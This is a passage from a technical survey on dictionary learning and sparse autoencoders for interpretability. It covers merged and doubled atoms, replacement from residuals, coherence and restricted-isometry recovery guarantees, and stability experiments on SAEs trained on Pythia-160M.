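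Only data points in which t₂ and t₃ occur with opposite signs could break the pattern. The merged atom is perpendicular to t₂ − t₃ and can't represent it, so two unrelated atoms fill the free places and move slightly towards t₂ − t₃. But in the 48-atom experiment, a given pair occurs with opposite signs in only about nine of 20,000 data points, whereas a typical atom occurs in about 830. Nine points are too few to move an atom far enough to change what thresholding selects in the next iteration.

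Schnass presented this as a proof sketch and expected any alternating algorithm to have trouble escaping from such dictionaries. In the revised version, published in a journal as *Dictionary learning* (2023), Pali and Schnass are more cautious, writing that such stable states "seem to exist" and leaving the full proof to later work. The experiments support the claim for ITKrM, but its extension to K-SVD and other algorithms is based on analogy.

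### How two atoms come to share a target

When two learned atoms are closer to the same true atom than to any other, both move quickly towards it, which leaves another true atom without a learned atom of its own. That true atom may already share a learned atom with a third. If not, it gradually pulls in the learned atom of the true atom most similar to it, until the learned atom is halfway between the two true atoms.

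Doubled atoms are hard to detect early. Let z be a unit vector perpendicular to t₁. The atoms (t₁ + z)/√2 and (t₁ − z)/√2 are both 45° from t₁ but perpendicular to each other, so a check for similar atoms would miss them even though both may be about to converge to t₁. Schnass used this idea to construct a starting dictionary with a coherence of only 0.52, and ITKrM lost 16 atoms when started from it.

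Schnass also proved that one iteration of ITKrM brings the learned dictionary closer to the true one when the learned atoms are not too similar and every true atom matches its own learned atom much better than any other. Doubled atoms violate the second condition, and checking it requires knowing the true dictionary. Because the theorem covers only one iteration, it doesn't guarantee convergence. Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, proved convergence over repeated iterations for two related algorithms, even when some atoms occur much more often than others. Their theorem also requires an initial dictionary that is either close to the true one or has each learned atom pointing to only one true atom.

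### Why a random replacement rarely helps

Once two atoms have converged to nearly the same direction, their inner product is close to one, so they are easy to find. The usual fix, which K-SVD also includes, is to replace one of them. But a replacement with a random direction is unlikely to be selected over the atoms that are already trained.

Schnass's larger experiment has 192 true atoms in 128 dimensions and six active atoms per data point. A random unit vector typically has an inner product of about 0.09 with any given true atom. The correct atoms have inner products near one with their targets, and the merged atom has about 0.71 with t₂ and t₃. In the idealised analysis, the new atom can be selected only when t₂ and t₃ are both active. If they have the same sign, the residual is zero and the selection produces no useful update. They have opposite signs in about 49 of the 120,000 points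 in each iteration. At those points, nearly 190 other atoms could also fill the two free places, so if all had equal chances, the new atom would get one useful update every two iterations.

Without noise, a single useful update would be enough. The new atom would jump almost exactly to the direction of t₂ − t₃, and would then match t₂ and t₃ as well as the merged atom does. Any small imbalance between the two atoms would grow, and after a few iterations one would settle on t₂ and the other on t₃. With noise, or while other atoms are still moving, false selections can be as common as useful ones, and the random atom then converges very slowly or not at all.

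### Finding replacements in the residuals

The residuals contain plenty of the information that the random atom lacks. Whenever exactly one of t₂ and t₃ is active and t₁ is not, the residual is half of t₂ − t₃, up to sign. In the larger experiment, this happens in about 5.9% of data points, or about 7,000 per iteration. By contrast, Pali and Schnass showed that the residual is close to any given one of the other true atoms in fewer than 0.1% of cases. If there are several merged atoms, the residuals form one group for each. Early in training, when a true atom is missing but has not yet merged with another, the residuals point to the missing atom itself.

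Schnass therefore ran a small clustering algorithm on the residuals while the main algorithm was training:

1. It keeps a few candidate directions, five in the larger experiment, which start at random.
2. It assigns each residual to the candidate with the largest absolute inner product and adds it, with a matching sign, to that candidate's running sum.
3. After a fifth of the data, the rescaled sums become the new candidates, and the process repeats. Each iteration of the main algorithm thus gives the candidates five rounds of training.
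4. In the last round, it counts how many residuals each candidate matches well. The required match is an inner product of at least √(2 log(2n)/m) times the residual's length, for n atoms in m dimensions.

The threshold in step 4 is about 0.3 here. The chance that a residual of pure noise passes it for a given candidate is at most 1 in 192. A candidate that fills a real gap should get roughly six times as many matches as it would from noise alone.

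Clustering is less sensitive to noise than K-SVD's clean-up rule, which Pali and Schnass regard as effectively random replacement when the data contain noise or outliers. Principal components, the directions in which the residuals vary most, are less sensitive to single outliers, but they tend to mix several gaps, which makes them weaker competitors for the merged atoms.

Merging two similar atoms frees a place in the dictionary for a candidate. Schnass compared three ways to merge a pair whose inner product exceeds a threshold: averaging the two, keeping the one that appears in more codes, and averaging them with weights equal to their use. Plain averaging can make a correct atom less accurate. If one atom is exactly right and the other has an inner product of 0.7 with it, their average has an inner product of only 0.92 with the true atom. The other two rules avoid this because the better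 atom usually appears in more codes. The candidate with the most matches takes the vacant place, unless it is too similar to an atom already in the dictionary. Any remaining candidates then replace atoms that no data point has used.

### What replacement achieved

In the larger experiment, 5% of the data points were pure noise, and a true atom counted as recovered if some learned atom had an inner product of at least 0.99 with it. Schnass averaged the results over 20 random starts. After 100 iterations, ITKrM had missed about 1% of the atoms without replacement, or roughly two of 192, and about 0.1% with random replacement. It found all 192 within 55 iterations when the replacement candidates came from the residuals, whichever threshold or combination rule Schnass used.

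Despite the argument above, random replacement works most of the time. It does slightly better with a high similarity threshold, because a low one sometimes removes an atom that would still have converged to its own target. Candidate replacement is faster with a low threshold. It replaced about 16 atoms per run at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.8 atoms per run at a threshold of 0.9, and the extra replacements did no harm.

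The safeguard for unused atoms was never triggered in any of Schnass's runs, because every atom was in use. Yet without replacement, about 1% of the true dictionary was missing, so counting unused atoms would not have revealed the problem. Schnass's data matched the sparse model closely, all atoms occurred equally often, and the dictionary had exactly the right size. Atoms can go unused on other data, as many did in Irofti's runs on image patches.

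### Learning the size of the dictionary

In practice nobody knows the right dictionary size. Schnass therefore split replacement into separate deletion and addition steps, so the algorithm can do either without the other. The assumed number of active atoms also starts at one and changes by at most one per iteration.

The adaptive version merges atoms whose inner product exceeds 0.7. It also deletes an atom if its reliable uses stay below a minimum number for several iterations in a row. A use is reliable if the coefficient is larger than noise or a wrong selection would normally produce. New atoms are protected for a few iterations, because an atom that starts as t₂ − t₃ needs time to become t₂ or t₃. A candidate joins the dictionary when enough residuals match it.

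With 192 true atoms and an average of six active per data point, this version found every atom whether it started with 128, 192 or 512. The minimum number of reliable uses mattered more when an average of ten atoms were active. With the lowest minimum, 128, the algorithm never recovered the full dictionary. Starting from 512 atoms, it ended with about one and a half times the true number, and only half the true atoms met the 0.99 standard. Almost all the others still had a match above 0.98, so the surplus atoms reduced accuracy only slightly.

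A higher minimum removes surplus atoms but can also remove rare ones. Schnass's middle setting required 621 reliable uses among 120,000 data points, so even a perfectly learned atom would fall short if it occurred in fewer than 0.5% of them. The average atom occurs in about 3%. On patches from two photographs, the ten most used atoms had more than ten times as many reliable uses as the ten least used. Doubling the minimum cut one dictionary from about 106 atoms to 54 and the other from 55 to 36. Reconstruction hardly worsened, but average error is a weak measure of how well rare patterns are reconstructed. Schnass acknowledged that the counting rule assumes atoms are used equally often, which the image data clearly violated.

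The method failed badly when the dictionary started too small and each data point had exactly one active atom, which looks like the easiest case. Suppose t₂ and t₃ share a merged atom and have a positive inner product r. The residuals correctly yield t₂ − t₃ as a new atom. But on a data point equal to t₂, the merged atom has an inner product of √((1 + r)/2), and the new atom only √((1 − r)/2). Because the code has room for only one atom, thresholding always selects the merged one, and the new atom is never updated. Schnass suggested selecting atoms in two passes and, in the second, also considering how well they match the residual.

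### Limiting coherence during training

Instead of waiting for atoms to coincide, an algorithm can try to keep them apart. Sigg, Dikk and Buhmann (2012), in *Learning Dictionaries with Bounded Self-Coherence*, did this by changing the dictionary update so that it minimises

‖Y − DX‖² + γ‖DᵀD − I‖².

The entries of DᵀD are the inner products between atoms, so the second term penalises every pair that isn't perpendicular. The constant γ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and coherence.

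They compared this with two methods that update the atoms first and separate them afterwards. K-SVD's clean-up may replace several atoms at once, and the new ones can resemble each other. INK-SVD, by Mailhé and colleagues, rotates each pair of overly similar atoms apart until the pair meets the threshold. A rotation can bring an atom closer to a third one, so the algorithm must go through the pairs repeatedly.

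The test used dictionaries of 1,000 atoms and 30,000 short pieces of speech from one speaker, each with 160 samples. Lowering K-SVD's similarity threshold worsened the reconstruction of new speech. INK-SVD improved it only for codes with more than about 80 atoms and worsened it for shorter ones. INK-SVD also failed to finish within 24 hours at a threshold of 0.1, which is close to the Welch bound of 0.07 for 1,000 atoms in 160 dimensions. Only the joint penalty consistently improved the reconstruction of new speech. Sigg and colleagues suspected this was because it optimizes error and coherence together.

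A penalty on the squared inner product between atoms is better at preventing doubled atoms than at separating them. For two unit vectors at an angle θ, the squared inner product is cos²θ, and its slope is proportional to sin 2θ. The penalty therefore pushes atoms apart most strongly at 45° and not at all when they coincide. Schnass decided against a penalty because it adds computation and can make the optimisation harder. Replacement also keeps the atoms that training has already found and uses them to locate the missing ones.

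Both approaches assume that the true atoms are not very similar to each other. In Schnass's larger experiment the true coherence was 0.32, so no threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 would treat two true atoms as copies. If a real dictionary contains two distinct atoms with an inner product of 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 would merge them.

### One latent for two features

SAEs can also merge directions, and the spare unit may then be a dead latent instead of a copy. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features and two latents. The features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they occur one at a time, and each has a weight of one in the loss. The SAE uses ReLU and keeps only the largest latent value.

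The first latent has the encoder direction (1, 1) and the atom (½, ½). The second latent's encoder direction and atom are both zero, and it never fires. On the input (1, 0), the first latent has a value of 1 and reconstructs (½, ½), leaving a residual of (½, −½) with a squared length of ½. The input (0, 1) leaves the opposite residual, (−½, ½), with the same squared length. The total loss is 1, although two working latents could bring it to zero.

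Gradient descent doesn't move either latent. The two residuals cancel, so the first latent's atom has no gradient. Each residual is also perpendicular to the atom (½, ½), so making the latent respond more or less strongly to either feature wouldn't reduce the reconstruction error to first order. The second latent is inactive, so it receives no gradient.

Tang and colleagues call such a state a partial minimum. The decoder is the best possible for the given encoder, and the encoder is the best possible for the given decoder among encoders that keep the same latents firing for the same features. This is weaker than a local minimum, because changing both together might still lower the loss. In this example, the first latent can move from the midpoint to either feature while the loss stays at 1. ITKrM, by contrast, returns a merged atom to the middle.

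The paper also has a theorem that such a state, a partial minimum with positive loss, exists for every way of dividing the features among the latents in which some latent covers several features, provided that some encoder can produce that division. The proof has a gap, because it shows that the encoder's gradient is zero along the encoder direction itself but doesn't show that it is zero in other directions.

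The gap matters when the features differ in weight. If (1, 0) has weight 2 and (0, 1) has weight 1, the best atom for the encoder direction (1, 1) is (⅔, ⅓), and the loss is 4/3. The gradient strengthens the latent's response to the common feature and weakens its response to the rare one. No partial minimum covers both, and the latent moves towards representing only the common feature, where the loss is 1. As with equally common features, the outcome depends on their overlap. If their inner product is positive, a merged state exists for any weights. A lone latent therefore tends to merge similar features and to drop the rarer of two unrelated ones.

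Tang and colleagues also apply their framework to feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept, such as dogs, fails to fire for one breed because another latent has taken over that breed. They prove that if an encoder can produce the pattern without absorption, some encoder can produce the pattern with it. This shows that absorption is possible, but not that training is more likely to produce it.

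### What the two analyses share

In both cases, one unit covers two features while another is wasted, and the residual is half the difference between the two features. The residual therefore shows where capacity is missing. AuxK, the loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual, relies on the same signal, though the assumptions are otherwise quite different.

| | Schnass | Tang and colleagues |
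|---|---|---|
| Wasted unit | A copy in regular use | A dead latent |
| Active features per data point | Several | At most one, approximately |
| Signs | Random | Never negative |
| Number of units | Equal to the number of true atoms | At least the number of features |
| How a unit enters the code | Its own atom matches the data | A separate encoder direction matches the data |

In Schnass's analysis, a random replacement learns something useful only in the rare case where t₂ and t₃ occur with opposite signs. This case can't arise in an SAE if features are never negative.

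Residual-based replacement also has trouble when only one feature is active. Suppose a revival method gives the dead latent in the two-feature example the residual direction (1, −1)/√2 for both its encoder and its atom. On the input (1, 0), the revived latent has a value of 0.71, but the merged latent has a value of 1 and is selected instead. This is Schnass's failure with one active atom, but an SAE can avoid it because its encoder directions need not have length one. If the new encoder direction is slightly longer than √2, the revived latent is selected on (1, 0) and the merged one is still selected on (0, 1). Training then moves each atom onto its own feature, and the loss falls to zero. The scale of a revived encoder can therefore matter as much as its direction.

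### Low loss without the true features

Tang and colleagues show that, under the approximation that features occur one at a time, the loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every feature on its own. If there are more latents than features, many solutions can satisfy this condition. In a demonstration with four features, the loss was almost zero even though none of the learned directions matched a true one.

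A smaller case shows how this can happen. Take the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) again, and four ReLU latents whose encoder directions and atoms are both (1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2 and their negatives. Each opposite pair reproduces the data along one diagonal, so the SAE reconstructs every point in the plane perfectly, but every latent lies at 45° to both feature axes. Representing one feature takes two latents, so a limit of one active latent would rule this solution out, and an L1 penalty would be larger for it than for the true solution. Tang and colleagues' basic loss has no such penalty.

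Their approximation also applies only narrowly. It requires each feature to be active with probability at most 1/n, where n is the number of features, so on average no more than one feature is active at a time. At exactly that limit, their bound on the approximation error is as large as the largest possible reconstruction error, so it guarantees nothing. Their synthetic benchmark has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each active 1% of the time, so about ten are active at once. The benchmark results are therefore evidence about SAEs, but they do not test the theorems under their stated conditions.

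### Anchoring some latents to known features

If many solutions fit equally well, extra information can help select the right one. Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls the encoder directions and atoms of a few chosen latents towards directions known to be meaningful. They hope that anchoring these latents will also help the others learn their features.

On the benchmark, they used SAEs with 16,000 latents, anchored 100 of the 1,000 features, and measured recovery of the other 900. A feature counted as recovered if some encoder direction had an inner product above 0.95 with it. Anchoring raised recovery from 84.9% to 87.6% for a TopK SAE and from 84.8% to 89.4% for a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs. Recovery stayed at 0% for a ReLU SAE, though its average best match improved from 0.21 to 0.25.

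A stricter sparsity limit improved recovery more than anchoring did. The TopK SAE recovered 86.7% of the features when it kept 128 latents per input, or 88.0% with anchors. Lowering the limit to 32 raised recovery to 100% without anchors. In a separate test of ReLU SAEs with 800 features, anchoring reportedly raised recovery from 0% to 100%, but with an average best match of only 0.44. The 100% recovery and the 0.44 average can't both be right, because the average would exceed 0.95 if every feature had passed the 0.95 threshold.

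The largest gain came from real data. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, for a standard set of labelled photographs. They used the average activations of 30 image classes as anchors, and also used class averages as the true features in the evaluation. For the TopK SAE, recovery rose from 0% to 24%, and the average best match rose from 0.52 to 0.85. These results show that anchoring aligns latents with class averages, including many that were not anchors. They are weaker evidence that the latents represent separate concepts, because class averages may share a large component and one latent can count as the best match for several classes.

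Tang and colleagues also tested whether re-initialising dead latents helps an SAE to leave a poor solution. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on a middle layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model. Re-initialising dead latents after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss than ordinary training. The result fits their account of dead latents, but they measured only the loss. In their own four-feature demonstration, the loss can be almost zero even when the SAE has not learned a single true feature.

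## Coherence and the recovery of sparse codes

A good replacement atom helps little if the code doesn't use it. Finding the right code and finding the right dictionary are separate problems. In the example with three atoms in a plane, the pursuit algorithm had the exact dictionary but represented d₁ + d₂ with the single atom d₃. Classical theory therefore assumes a known dictionary and bounds how many atoms can be active before the code becomes ambiguous or algorithms stop finding it. These bounds depend on how much the atoms overlap.

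### A guarantee from the worst pair

The simplest measure of overlap is the coherence μ, which depends only on the most similar pair of atoms. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, considered data points that are exact combinations of k unit-length atoms. He proved that if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then no other code with k or fewer atoms gives the same data point, and both orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit find the correct one. Donoho and Elad, and separately Gribonval and Nielsen, had already proved the parts about uniqueness and basis pursuit.

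To see why the code is unique, suppose two different codes with k atoms each give the same data point. Their difference is a combination of at most 2k atoms that sums to zero. Let s be the number of atoms in this combination and c its largest absolute coefficient, and take the inner product of the sum with the atom that has this coefficient. That atom's term has size c, and the other s − 1 terms each have size at most μc. They can cancel it only if (s − 1)μ ≥ 1, which means s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. Since s is at most 2k, two such codes can't exist when 2k < 1 + 1/μ.

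A similar argument shows why orthogonal matching pursuit succeeds. Let a be the largest absolute coefficient in the true code. The atom with this coefficient has an absolute inner product with y of at least a − (k − 1)μa, because each other active atom can reduce it by at most μa. For an inactive atom, the absolute inner product is at most kμa. The algorithm therefore picks an active atom if (2k − 1)μ < 1, which is the same condition as before. After it removes that atom's contribution, the residual is still a combination of the k true atoms, so the argument applies again. The residual is always perpendicular to the atoms already chosen, so the algorithm never picks one twice and finishes after k steps.

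The three atoms in the plane have a coherence of ½, so the guarantee covers only one active atom. No guarantee for these atoms could cover two, because d₁ + d₂ = −d₃ gives the same signal both a two-atom code and a one-atom code. Tropp showed that the bound is also the best possible in higher dimensions, for m + 1 atoms with equal overlaps.

Real activations are never exact combinations of a few atoms. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, warned that sparse codes are generally unstable under noise, but showed that they are stable when they are sparse enough and the atoms overlap little. The version of this result in *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) requires (4k − 1)μ < 1, which halves the permitted number of active atoms.

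### 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 40 latents active per token. For a dictionary of this size, the Welch bound puts the coherence at no less than

√((4,096 − 768)/(768 × 4,095)) ≈ 0.0325.

Even for a dictionary that reached this minimum, the guarantee would cover only codes with at most 15 active atoms. Extending it to 40 active atoms requires a coherence below 1/79, or about 0.013, which is impossible for 4,096 atoms in fewer than 2,474 dimensions.

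Random atoms have much higher coherence than the minimum. Their inner products have a standard deviation of only 0.036, but there are 8.4 million pairs, and the largest absolute value among them is typically about 0.19. The guarantee then covers three active atoms, or two if the coherence reaches 0.2. In a trained dictionary, a single pair of nearly identical atoms can bring the coherence close to one, and the guarantee then covers only one active atom.

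Reviving dead latents has little effect on the best possible recovery guarantee. With 32,768 atoms instead of 4,096, the Welch bound still allows guaranteed recovery of codes with 14 active atoms. But a single revived latent that duplicates an existing atom removes almost the whole guarantee, however low the coherence among the other atoms.

Coherence depends on a single pair of atoms, which can be misleading, so Tropp proposed a finer measure, cumulative coherence. It is the largest total of absolute inner products between one atom and k others. In his example, neighbouring atoms in a chain have an inner product of 1/5, which shrinks by another factor of five with each further step. For this chain, coherence guarantees recovery of only two active atoms, while cumulative coherence guarantees it for any finite number. Random atoms gain little from the finer measure because each has several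 inner products of about 0.12 or more, so the limit stays at three or four active atoms.

### Restricted isometry

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, measured overlap within whole groups of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property of order k with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Dx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every code x with at most k nonzero coefficients. Decoding such a code roughly preserves its length. If the property holds for order 2k with δ below 1, every code with k active atoms is unique. The difference between two codes for the same data point has at most 2k nonzero coefficients and decodes to zero, so the left-hand inequality forces it to be zero. A stricter condition, which involves groups of up to 3k atoms, guarantees that basis pursuit finds the code.

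This approach permits more active atoms because it accounts for overlaps that cancel. The coherence argument uses the worst case, in which all the overlaps in a group have the largest possible size and add up in the same direction. Random atoms have overlaps of both signs, which mostly cancel. For a typical group of 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, decoding multiplies the squared length of a code by between about 0.46 and 1.75. The coherence argument, with μ = 0.19, only bounds the factor between 0 and 16. Candes and Tao proved that for random dictionaries with a fixed ratio of atoms to dimensions, the permitted k grows in proportion to the dimension, rather than to its square root as under the coherence guarantee.

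The proven constants are tiny, however. With twice as many atoms as dimensions, the proof guarantees recovery only for codes that use up to 0.023% of the atoms, which is less than one atom in a dictionary of 1,536. In Candes and Tao's experiments at this ratio, basis pursuit recovered codes that used up to about 17% of the atoms, and they called their bounds overly pessimistic. Restricted isometry explains why recovery scales well for random dictionaries, but it doesn't give a useful limit on the number of active atoms for an SAE of this size.

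### Checking a learned dictionary

A trained dictionary would have to be checked for the restricted isometry property, and 4,096 atoms form about 10¹⁷⁰ groups of 80. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012) proved in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* that the test is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case.

Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether an integer matrix has k linearly dependent columns. They scale the matrix down until the right-hand inequality is guaranteed to hold. If k columns are dependent, some nonzero sparse code decodes to zero, and the property fails for every δ below 1. If no k columns are dependent, the integer entries keep every group of k columns at least a small, computable distance from dependence, so the property holds for some δ below 1 but extremely close to it. An efficient test for restricted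 isometry would therefore also solve the original problem.

*The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) proved that computing the smallest valid δ is also NP-hard. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extended the result to approximate tests for every δ between 0 and 1, but left open how hard the problem is for typical random matrices.

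All these results concern the worst case, and Bandeira and colleagues point out that some dictionaries are easy to certify, for example through their coherence when k is small. Disproving the property can also be easy, because a single group of atoms that violates it is enough. If two atoms have an inner product of r, δ is at least |r|, so an atom and its exact opposite make δ at least 1. Nelson and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that found many nearly opposite pairs in trained SAEs. Such a pair is less harmful in an SAE than the theory suggests, because the latent values of an ordinary SAE are never negative. With signed coefficients, either atom could represent the same data point, but with nonnegative values only one of them fits.

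### Typical codes

A guarantee for every code must also cover very rare cases. Tropp (2010), in *The Sparsity Gap*, gives an example from signal processing called the Dirac comb, which is a row of evenly spaced spikes. It is a sum of √m spikes and also a sum of √m sine waves, so it has two equally sparse codes in a dictionary that contains both, and sparsity can't determine which is right. This ambiguity depends on an exact match between the coefficients, which would almost never arise by chance.

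Tropp drew the coefficients from a continuous distribution. A data point with k active atoms then almost surely has no alternative code made of t entirely different atoms unless k + t exceeds √k/μ, where μ is the dictionary's coherence. For 40 active atoms at the lowest possible coherence, an alternative would need at least 155 atoms. For random atoms with a coherence of 0.19, √k/μ is only 33, which is already below 40, so the theorem rules out no alternatives. If the support is also random, codes are very likely unique up to about m/log n active atoms, times an unspecified constant, for n atoms in m dimensions. This result requires the atoms to be spread evenly over the space, with a coherence below roughly 1/log n.

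Uniqueness alone doesn't ensure that an algorithm finds the code. For basis pursuit and randomly drawn codes, *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* gives a success probability of at least

1 − 2n·exp(−1/(8μ²k)).

With 4,096 atoms at the lowest possible coherence and 40 of them active, this expression is far below zero. It is positive only for 13 or fewer active atoms, and the worst-case guarantee already covers those cases. Average-case theorems allow many more active atoms as the dimension grows, but 768 dimensions are too few for this one to improve on the worst-case guarantee.

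### What follows when the guarantee fails

None of these results, with their known constants, covers 40 active atoms at this size. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so their failure means that some codes may be ambiguous, but it doesn't show that the codes of actual tokens are.

*A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that if any m atoms in m dimensions are independent, any code with fewer than (m + 1)/2 nonzero coefficients can be unique. In 768 dimensions, that allows up to 384. This limit ignores noise and the difficulty of finding the code. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical estimate. In its simulations, recovery began to work at about m = 2k ln(n/k) dimensions, where k of the n atoms are active. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, this rule permits about 105 active atoms, so 40 should cause no difficulty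 if the atoms are close to random and the dictionary is correct.

Trained atoms are not random, and those that overlap may be the ones that tend to be active together. Better training wouldn't necessarily separate them. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, analysed dictionaries that perfectly minimise the reconstruction loss plus an L1 penalty. Such a dictionary can contain two strongly aligned atoms, provided that each atom's concept still reaches its extreme values while the other's is absent. If the two concepts are never absent together, the aligned pair is unstable. High coherence can therefore come from doubling or from two concepts with similar directions, and in the second case the guarantee does not apply even to the correct dictionary.

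### Isometry on the supports that occur

Nelson and colleagues check only the groups that arise in the data, rather than all 10¹⁷⁰. They take two inputs, form the union of their supports, and require the isometry inequality only for that group. They ask whether two SAEs trained separately on the same data end up with the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. This is a more modest aim than recovering the model's true concepts.

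Two SAEs can share a dictionary and still encode the same input differently. Suppose four atoms lie in one plane. Every point in the plane is a combination of atoms one and two, and also of atoms three and four. One SAE can always use the first pair and the other always the second, while both reconstruct every input equally well.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionaries and the codes nearly agree:

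- Both SAEs reconstruct every input with a small enough error.
- Both satisfy the isometry inequality on the unions of supports that occur.
- For every atom, there are two observed supports that share this atom and no other.
- For each support, the coefficients vary enough to fill a region of k dimensions.

The proof treats each support as a flat k-dimensional patch. When reconstruction error is low, each patch of one SAE must lie close to a patch of the other. If two patches of the same SAE share only one atom, they intersect in a line along that atom, so matching the patches also matches the atoms. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

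After the paper was accepted, the group formalised the proof in the proof-checking language Lean and found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak, so they replaced it with the condition in the last item above. They have now verified the main argument in Lean, and a conventional proof connects it to the assumption about the data distribution.

The theorem doesn't apply to any SAE they trained, because it permits too little error. For inputs of length one and 40 active latents, the residual's length must be at most about 0.01 on every input, even with the most favourable constants. Their standard SAE on Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to a residual length of about 0.4.

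They also measure isometry by an average, which can hide a severe violation of the theorem's condition. For each input, they take the 80 latents with the largest values before sparsification, compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between their atoms, and average the squared deviations from 1. Random atoms would score about 0.10. An exact linear dependence, which makes one eigenvalue zero and violates the inequality completely, adds only 1/80 to the score directly. A low score therefore indicates little overlap on average, but it doesn't establish that the condition holds.

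### One pass or several

Even with a good dictionary, an SAE's encoder has to compute the code in a single pass. Suppose 40 random atoms are active with a coefficient of one, and the encoder directions equal the atoms. Each latent receives its own coefficient plus interference from the other active atoms, which has a standard deviation of about 0.23. About four of the 4,056 inactive latents then exceed 0.7, and about four of the active ones fall below it. TopK therefore selects about 36 correct latents and four wrong ones. It does worse if the coefficients vary, because interference makes weakly active atoms hard to distinguish from inactive ones.

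An iterative solver can correct these mistakes. It decodes its current estimate, subtracts the result from the data point, and uses the residual to improve the estimate. This removes interference from atoms it has already found. Nelson and colleagues built a learned version of this procedure, based on a design by Gregor and LeCun (2010), into an SAE. The encoder runs five steps, and between steps a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix lets each latent adjust the others. Training took about five hours instead of four.

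They compared four SAEs, each of which adds one change to the one before:

- TopK is the standard version.
- AbsTopK keeps the k largest values by absolute size, so coefficients can be negative.
- iSAE adds a penalty on the isometry score.
- iSAE-ME adds the multistep encoder.

For every type, they trained several SAEs from different random seeds and compared them in pairs. "Dictionary match" in the tables below is the average absolute cosine between paired atoms. "Code overlap" is the number of atoms in both supports divided by the number in at least one. They computed code overlap once with each SAE's own encoder and once with orthogonal matching pursuit on the same learned dictionary.

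The noiseless synthetic data came from 4,096 true atoms in 768 dimensions. In the independent case the atoms were random, and in the clustered case some groups of atoms pointed in similar directions.

| Synthetic data | Squared error | Isometry score | Dictionary match | Code overlap, encoder | Code overlap, pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
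| Independent: AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Independent: iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Independent: iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Clustered: TopK | 0.357 | 0.120 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
| Clustered: AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
| Clustered: iSAE | 0.319 | 0.095 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Clustered: iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.230 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

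In the independent case, two AbsTopK runs learn nearly the same atoms, but their encoders have only about 26 of the 40 active atoms in common. Pursuit on the same dictionaries raises the overlap from 0.487 to 0.914. The multistep encoder closes this encoder gap and nearly solves the task, although the coherence guarantee holds for at most 15 active atoms at this size. TopK's poor result is less informative, because the synthetic coefficients had both signs and a TopK latent can represent only one sign.

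On Pythia-160M the pattern changes.

| Pythia-160M | Squared error | Isometry score | Dictionary match | Code overlap, encoder | Code overlap, pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents. Allowing negative coefficients raises this to about 31 but slightly increases the error. The isometry penalty reduces the similarity between atoms from nearly twice the random level to just above it. It also makes pursuit codes more stable, as the theory predicts, but makes the SAE's own codes less stable, reducing their overlap from 0.631 to 0.526.

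The multistep encoder gives the lowest error and the least stable supports. Its coefficients agree better between runs than TopK's (a relative difference of 0.297 compared with 0.492), but less well than those of the other two. According to the paper's abstract, both versions of iSAE have lower error and better stability. On Pythia, however, iSAE is more stable than TopK but has a larger error, while iSAE-ME has a smaller error but less stable supports and atoms. The multistep encoder also made codes less stable on DINOv2, an image model.

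Pursuit is less stable than the SAE's own encoder in every row of the Pythia table, the reverse of the synthetic result. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, and they acknowledge that the dictionaries may be too small. Noise could also contribute. When a sixth of each activation's squared length doesn't fit the model, a solver that aggressively reduces the residual may choose between similar atoms based on that sixth. The differences had little effect on one practical test, in which all four types detected given concepts with 90.6% to 90.9% accuracy.

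### New combinations of concepts

A one-pass encoder learns from the combinations of atoms that occur in training, so it may fail on others. An iterative solver computes each code from scratch and does not depend on these combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by withholding some combinations from training. For example, concepts 1 and 2 might appear together in training, as might 2 and 3, while 1 and 3 appear together only in the test. They used synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 concepts and an iterative solver called FISTA, which minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty.

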